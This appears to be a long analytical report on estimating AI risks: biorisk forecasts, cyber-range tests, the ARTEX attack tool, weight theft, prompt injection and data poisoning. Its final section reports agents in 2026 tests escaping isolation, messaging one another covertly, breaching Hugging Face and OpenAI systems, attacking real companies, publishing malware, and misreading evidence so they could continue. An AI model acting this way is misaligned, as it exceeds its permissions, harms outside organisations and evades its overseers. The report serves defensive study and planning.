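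The ransomware model for small enterprises is the most useful of the nine to the hospital managers, because it is the only one built on human estimates and its target category includes healthcare. But the researchers assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards on the AI, and they did not model defenders who improve their own systems in response. They also counted only economic damage, so the model excludes the death of a patient whose ambulance had to go to a more distant hospital. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage, and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

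### Biological risk: the forecasts and the trial

The risk from biological weapons is harder to estimate because the feared event is too rare to count past cases. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% for 2028.

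The researchers then asked for the same probability under various assumptions. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting skill, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Adding two safeguards to the second case lowered the estimate to 0.4%: keeping the most advanced models closed and protected against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

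That last estimate is encouraging, but it depends on safeguards that apply to the models people can get. If open-weight models catch up with the leading closed models as quickly as the Government Office for Science estimates, a rule that binds only the closed ones won't be enough for long.

Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. But a test of written troubleshooting is several steps away from an epidemic, because somebody has to want to cause one, turn advice into laboratory work, and succeed in spreading the result. The risk is therefore not necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition for that forecast has been met.

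Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

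The main outcome was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is well within what chance would produce.

This result is too imprecise to show whether AI made a difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction in success or a rate more than two and a half times as high. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

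Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A risk model that treats each step as a pass or a fail, as SaferAI's does, would leave out the benefit of getting further without finishing.

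Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching. The trial could understate the real danger because newer models know more and people may be learning to use them better. It could also overstate the danger because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

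### What the forecasters got wrong

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the actual results.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
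| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to be sure. The forecasters as a whole expected AI to more than double the success rate.

Forecasters in the two studies made opposite mistakes. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass the virology test, and they expected mid-2025 AI to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. Planners who correct only the first mistake will overestimate the danger, but if they correct only the second, they will be late to notice when the danger grows.

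SaferAI's cyber estimates also required experts to infer real-world success from test scores, and the experts had no trial to check their estimates against. The gap between test scores and real-world success may be smaller in cybersecurity, where an AI agent can carry out a step itself instead of explaining it to a beginner in a laboratory. But the laboratory trial is still a good reason not to triple the estimated chance of success at a step just because a benchmark score has tripled.

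The trial changed the forecasts of an outbreak only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. They said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their original estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, presumably because skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

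The first survey also casts doubt on the 1.5% figure. It took place after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different people about slightly different events. Still, people may say that a test result would alarm them and then not be alarmed when it happens.

### A ranking of 24 risks

Planners with a wider remit than hospitals also want to know which AI risks to study first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something such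 as democracy.

The experts estimated that if governments and companies carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical countermeasures, the experts still put all 24 risks above 5% and five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

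These figures are hard to take literally. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but nobody can work out how much lower because the experts weren't describing specific chains of events. Two experts who gave the same number for cyberattacks may have imagined different attacks, one causing deaths and the other financial losses. The scale treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in losses.

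Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 17% to 26%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so asking more experts would narrow it even if they were all wrong.

In SaferAI's terms, this is estimation without scenario building. It gives a government some idea of where to look first, and the order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages. The hospital managers can't use it to set a budget, because it contains no steps toward harm that they could make more difficult.

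### False precision and hidden estimates

Critics say, with good evidence, that such numbers make guesswork look like measurement. In the survey of 77 forecasters, a quarter put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Quoting only the median of 0.3% hides this 200-fold difference. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the research then available was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods. Stating an estimate precisely does not strengthen the evidence behind it, and Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give too much weight to figures that look exact.

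The usual reply, which Millett made about scenarios, is that without numbers nobody has to explain their judgement. If the hospital managers spend nothing on securing the contractor's login, they have in effect judged the risk to be small. Numbers also help people find where they disagree, as in the dispute over the AI 2027 dates. Murray and colleagues published their estimates partly for this reason. Two people who argue about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" may disagree only about how many new criminals it will attract.

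The reply is convincing for the individual steps but much less so for the total. An engineer can test whether an intruder can get from the contractor's login to the main network, and correct the 0.2 estimate if it is wrong, but nobody can test a 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic within a useful time.

Some researchers prefer broad bands. Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and others with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, meant for new or rare dangers with little historical data. Britain's National Risk Register also places threats in bands, on a grid of likelihood and impact. Bands reflect how little people know, but they can hide important changes. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, the hospital's risk could triple from 2% to 6% without changing bands.

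A better safeguard is to keep the whole range and check whether the decision changes within it. Switching off the contractor's login when nobody needs it might halve the likelihood of the first step, and with it the number of successful attacks. In the table of nine values, successful attacks ranged from 1.5 to 24 a year across 100 hospital groups, so halving them would save each group between £150,000 and £2.4 million a year on average. If the change costs each group £100,000 a year, the managers should make it whichever value is right.

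The average saving can be a poor guide for an organisation that could not survive a single bad year. Murray and colleagues note that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount. A hospital group that would go bankrupt after losing £20 million has reason to pay more for protection than it would save on average.

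If the same measure cost £1 million a year, it would pay for itself only if it faced more than ten successful attacks a year, which happens in three of the nine cases. The managers would then have a reason to narrow the range before buying it. They could ask their insurer and the national response team how many attempts hospitals like theirs now face, and pay a security firm to test how easily an intruder could get from the contractor's login to the main network.

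## Scenarios of cyberattack by means of AI and against AI systems

The hospital managers wanted to know how easily an intruder could get from the contractor's login to the main network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a similar problem in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The managers can use its results, along with reports of real attacks, as a starting point for scenarios in which attackers use AI.

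### Results in simulated networks

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company with weak defences. An attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model finished it in six of ten attempts and a second range in three of ten. Capability can therefore rise sharply without the release of a new model.

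AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and its defences include encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI planted no weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

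AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on the cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, but a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so it may still fail sometimes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts its median run at 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received a goal and no hints, and they ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it.

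The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' built-in protections, and nobody was watching the network. A router that AISI had misconfigured also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though the models had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The next version of the simulation will test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who start inside.

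In the hospital's event tree, Zero Energy best matches the step where criminals already inside take control of the main network. The managers had assumed that AI would raise the chance of success at this step from 0.2 to 0.4. If every criminal had a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, 0.8 would be a reasonable assumption, and successful attacks would double from six a year to twelve. But the test provides no evidence about the next step, staying unnoticed. If a fast agent sets off so many alarms that the chance of staying unnoticed falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the total returns to six.

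The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets and better tools would probably improve the results. This fairly describes the models' skill, but real attacks could still succeed less often than simulated ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks the newest models can perhaps already break into some British organisations unaided, and notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

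AISI's measurements of growth are harder to use than they were a year ago. Its estimate of the doubling time of the time horizon for cyber tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the yearly growth in task length from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new rate, because only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra used 29 times as many in its median run on Zero Energy. A scenario for late 2027 could use 4.7 months as its middle case, but at least one version should include another jump like the one in April.

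### Attacks outside the laboratory

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers got past the agent's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and presenting it as a security test. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

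That percentage measures labour and doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords. The figures come only from Anthropic, which sells the model the attackers used and promotes it for defence.

A year later, attackers no longer needed a state's resources. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes an open-source program that turns a goal written in plain language into commands for AI agents. ARTEX contains no model, so users connect one of their choice. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests, but since at least August a variety of attackers have used it against banks, governments, healthcare organisations and others. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South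 Korea, attackers stole personal information that financial institutions held on about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

Other ARTEX figures are less certain. According to the FBI's alert, a break-in at ConnectWise, an IT management company, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins, and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* also treats the number as attempts. Scenario writers should use the weaker claim of attempted sign-ins. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, but nobody knows how many belong to criminals. The FBI's alert names no hospital that attackers breached with ARTEX. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no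 evidence linking ARTEX to the outages that hit American banks, airports and online services that month.

ARTEX's choice of targets matters most to the hospital managers. According to the FBI, it is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and connections to outside companies. It can break into a weak supplier and move on to the supplier's customers, as in the story of the shared contractor. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that its agents set off defenders' sensors but move too fast for many defenders to keep up. In some intrusions, ordinary security software stopped the agents from spreading to the central servers.

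### What decides between attack and repair

Suppose a software maker publishes a fix for the contractor's remote-access program. Criminals need *E* days from then to build a working attack, and the hospitals need *P* days to install the fix. If *P* is larger, the hospitals are exposed for *P* − *E* days. With *E* at 10 and *P* at 60, they are exposed for 50 days. (These numbers are invented.)

AI is unlikely to shorten both times equally. Criminals mostly have to analyse code and try things out, which an AI agent can do overnight. A hospital has to wait until the scanner's manufacturer approves the update and no patient needs the scanner. If AI cuts *E* from 10 days to 1 and *P* from 60 to 50, the exposure only falls from 50 days to 49. Criminals were already so much faster than hospitals that the exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly hospitals install fixes. Haigh advises organisations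 to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

If criminals find the flaw before the software maker does, *E* is negative. An attack that starts 30 days before the fix appears leaves the same hospitals exposed for 90 days. Software makers can avoid this by using AI to search their own code first. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the systems found 54 of 70 flaws (77%) in the 2025 final and patched 43, at $152 per fix. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found only 37%. Today's models are far stronger, but hospitals still have to install a patch after the maker writes it.

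A wave of new fixes can harm organisations that are slow to install them, because criminals can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker repaired, then attack everyone who still runs the old one. Hospitals therefore benefit from faster discovery of flaws only if they install the fixes quickly.

The cost of an attempt determines how many targets are worth attacking. If a successful attack earned a criminal $100,000 and each attempt cost $168, the median cost of a run on Zero Energy, he would break even with one success in about 600 attempts. His real costs are higher because he also has to find a way in and launder the money. Weaker models can be much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run on a cyber range cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though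 DeepSeek's model made much less progress. DeepSeek's small "Flash" models dominate on the ARTEX installations that attackers control, perhaps because they are cheap and show no sign of refusing requests described as security testing.

Access to the best models can favour defenders, because developers can give them new models first and block suspicious customers. But defenders can also lose that access. BleepingComputer's *US Gov asks Anthropic to ban 'foreign national' access to Fable, Mythos* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, and the company suspended both worldwide. A British hospital that relied on either model for defence would have lost that defence, while criminals could have kept using models they had already downloaded.

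How long a restriction on closed models delays attackers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI also found the open models' safeguards easy to get past. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, it complied after a few more attempts.

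Later evidence points towards the longer end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was well below the frontier, although it beat GLM-5.2 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For attacks on whole networks, a lag of seven months is therefore better supported than four. The Government Office for Science's three-month estimate covers AI models in general. None of these figures shows how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

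### Two futures for December 2027

The managers can now write two scenarios from different values of the same variables. (The numbers are assumptions, not forecasts.)

| Variable | Fast Repair | Long Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds most serious flaws first | Software makers | Software makers for new products, criminals for old ones |
| Time from a published fix to a working attack | 1 day | 1 day |
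| Time for hospitals to install an urgent fix | 1 day | 60 days |
| Cost of an attempt | $20 | $20 |
| Access to the best models | Software makers and hospitals get them first | A few large companies, mostly American |
| Lag of open-weight models | 10 months | 4 months |

In Fast Repair, AI companies give software makers their strongest models months before anyone else gets them. The makers fix most of the serious flaws in their current products, and hospitals install urgent fixes the day they are released. The contractor's login works only during appointments, and scanners too old to update are kept on a separate network. Criminals make many more attempts than in 2026, but their agents set off alarms, and an AI system at the hospital disconnects the affected machines within minutes. A few attacks still succeed each year, and the hospitals restore their records from offline copies.

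This future is plausible because defenders have advantages. A software maker has the source code and can fix a flaw once for all its customers. The defences in the story are also familiar. Haigh says the tools and standards to protect organisations already exist, but the urgency is new. His list includes taking unnecessary services off the internet, disconnecting old systems that nobody can monitor, and testing backups.

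In Long Exposure, the same AI tools find so many flaws that hospital staff cannot test all the fixes, and they still install them every two months, as they did in 2025. Criminals study each fix and have an attack ready the next day. In the spring, a developer releases an open-weight model that can get through a defended network without human direction. Gangs use it to attack suppliers that serve many hospitals, including the contractor. The attacks set off many alerts, but they start on a Saturday night and are over before anyone reads them.

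Attackers are equally fast and pay the same in both futures. Most of the difference comes from how quickly the hospitals install fixes, and they control much of that. An organisation that takes 60 days to install a fix would be at risk even if open-weight models lagged by 10 months, because ARTEX already works with the models that criminals can download today.

Both futures may also come true at once, for different organisations. In 2025 the NCSC predicted a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. A national average would hide this divide, so a health minister would learn more by asking how long the slowest tenth of hospitals take to install an urgent fix.

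### A timeline from restricted to downloadable

Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the ability the two OpenAI models showed on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with AISI's lag of four to seven months, a comparable open-weight model could appear between January and April 2027. If 100 hospital groups started preparing in December 2026 and needed a year, they would finish eight to eleven months after that.

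| Date | AI models | Hospital groups |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | No change |
| December 2026 | AISI publishes its Zero Energy results | They start listing exposed systems |
| January 2027 | Open-weight equivalent, if the lag is four months | They are still listing |
| April 2027 | Open-weight equivalent, if the lag is seven months | Suppliers are testing fixes |
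| June 2027 | Anyone can download such a model | The first groups install the fixes |
| November 2027 | Newer models are stronger still | The last groups finish |

If the groups finish at an even rate from June to the end of November, the average group finishes around the start of September. It is then exposed for about eight months if the lag is four months, or five months if the lag is seven.

The managers can use this timeline to compare improvements. In the four-month case, installing twice as fast once they begin in June would cut the average exposure from eight months to six and a half. Starting three months earlier at the original speed would cut it to five. The delay before installation begins adds more exposure than slow installation in this case, so the sector should press its suppliers to test fixes sooner. The hospitals could also put the contractor's login behind a private connection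 within a month, before the fixes are ready.

The dates could easily be wrong. Open-weight developers may take longer to repeat a large jump, or the first open model with this ability may be too expensive for most criminals to run. But criminals do not need to wait for an open model if they can trick a closed one, as the espionage group did in 2025. The timeline also reduces the problem to a list of known fixes. On Zero Energy the models devised their own techniques, so a hospital that installs every fix still needs people who can spot an intruder and disconnect machines.

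### Theft of model weights

An attacker can avoid the lag by stealing a closed model. Anyone who copies the model's weights (its trained parameters) can use it as freely as an open-weight model, and the developer cannot cut off that access as it could by cancelling a customer's account.

In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five levels of security for weights, each defined by the attackers it should withstand:

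| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The levels are useful because they let a company say which attackers it is protecting its model from. But AI changes what each kind of attacker can do. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions, so a defence that stopped most amateurs in 2024 may stop far fewer now. A company that wants to stay at the same level has to keep improving its security.

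Model weights have already leaked once through people with legitimate access, when Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023 and somebody soon posted it online. Attackers are also stealing access to closed models. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI services, and the attackers used stolen keys to run the search for more. Amazon has moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, but could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere. These cases don't show that criminals can steal weights from a leading company's servers. Zero Energy makes the possibility of such theft more worrying, because it imitates a company with valuable research to protect.

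The risk of theft would grow if companies stored their best models in more data centres or let more employees copy them. A large model's size helps the defender because the weights take longer to send out. If they fill one terabyte, a thief can transfer them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. Keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access also helps, but neither measure stops a patient, trusted insider.

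### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A hospital's AI scheduling agent reads referral letters from outside and books appointments. An attacker could write a letter containing instructions for the agent, such as to send him other patients' details. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the letter as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow.

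Researchers have demonstrated the attack against commercial products. In 2025, the firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but the NCSC warned later that year that developers may never eliminate the underlying weakness.

A low success rate offers limited protection. If one malicious letter in 100 works and an attacker sends 500, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%, provided the attempts are independent. Training the model better lowers the rate, but the attacker can send more letters. The damage depends more on what the agent is allowed to do. One letter might cause an agent that can only propose appointments to double-book a scanner, but it could cause a data breach if the agent can also search every patient's record and send email.

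More permissions would make this worse, and so would agents that act on one another's messages, because a single letter could then affect systems that never read it. The hospital can limit the danger by splitting the work between two programs. The first, which has no access to records, reads the letter and fills in a fixed form with the patient's name, the type of scan and the urgency. The second books the appointment from the form. An attacker could still lie about the urgency, but he would have almost no way to give other orders through the form. The assistant would be less flexible, which staff may resent when an unusual case doesn't fit the form.

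### Poisoned data and components

Attackers can also interfere before the hospital switches the system on, by adding misleading examples to the model's training data or tampering with the software around it. In 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so an attacker did not need to control a fixed share of the training data. The researchers tested a harmless behaviour in fairly small models, so their result does not show that 250 documents would plant a subtle and dangerous behaviour in a frontier model.

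Tampering with software is a more familiar threat and probably the more urgent one for a hospital. Stanton reports that in November 2026 hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a website tool, to insert malicious code into sites associated with at least 178 organisations. Nothing connects that attack to AI, but AI systems also depend on shared components. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ranked the compromise of software dependencies first among its emerging threats for 2030.

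The risk would increase if many hospitals retrained their models automatically on data from the internet, or installed new components without testing them. Hospitals can reduce the risk by recording where data and software come from, checking that files match what the supplier published, and keeping the last version they trust. IT Weapons' *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* describes advice of this kind from American, Australian and other government agencies. Such checks are weaker when the supplier has been fooled, because its poisoned files will match what it published. Testing the system on cases with known answers can catch some poisoned files, but may miss an attack that uses a rare trigger phrase.

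All these attacks matter more in Fast Repair, where hospitals let AI install fixes and disconnect machines. An attacker who hijacks that AI gets the permissions of the hospital's most trusted administrator. Managers should therefore make sure that the AI can't access the offline backups and that a person can still restore records without it.

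## Scenarios of AI agents acting without authorization

An AI system that can install fixes and disconnect machines could also harm a hospital even if no attacker hijacks it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents had attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations outside the test they were undergoing. Scenario writers can now base scenarios with AI as the actor on these cases.

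### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI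 had already released.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran their own commands on the company's servers on 11 July, and spread through several groups of servers on 12 July. They obtained limited private data and credentials to the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

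OpenAI could have stopped this much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the board or what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the board, the tests resumed, and agents built another within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

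Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many of these were probably impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flags by other means, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most were interested in both.

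OpenAI's scoring program made no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first day and passed.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, because many ran to millions of words. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they studied. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their account of motives.

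### Breaches at Anthropic and AISI

The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million records, which turned up no others as serious. In all four cases, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

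- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
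- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

When Anthropic made its first disclosure, it had reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed the break-in.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and dates the incident to 25–28 July. Cyber Daily reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of those attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code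 into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into accepting it. These efforts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

Scenario writers can use these cases to show what agents are able to do, but not to estimate how often they will do it, because the rates differ widely. The rate is 8% in AISI's tests (ten of 122 runs) and one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first report (six runs). Anthropic's total includes every run in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, while AISI's agents all had access. In a first scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside.

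### Three explanations

People have explained these events in three ways: somebody set up the test badly, the agent pursued its assigned task too far, or the agent had aims of its own. Better isolation fixes a bad test, and clearer limits and better training may help with an agent that goes too far. These measures would not be enough for an agent with its own aims, because it could behave well in tests and wait for a better opportunity.

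| Case | Badly set up test | Task pursued too far | Aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Contributed: weak isolation, impossible tasks, no monitoring of reasoning | Strong evidence | No clear evidence, but agents took on one another's goals |
| Anthropic's four cases | Explains how Claude reached real systems | Strong evidence for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, weaker for the other two | None found |
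| AISI's live tests | Contributed: safeguards off, limits not stated | Best explanation so far | None reported |

In July, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because Claude had kept writing that everything it encountered was a simulation. Anthropic revised this view after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

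By contrast, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so clear instructions might have prevented this attack. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring given that it carried on attacking in most reruns.

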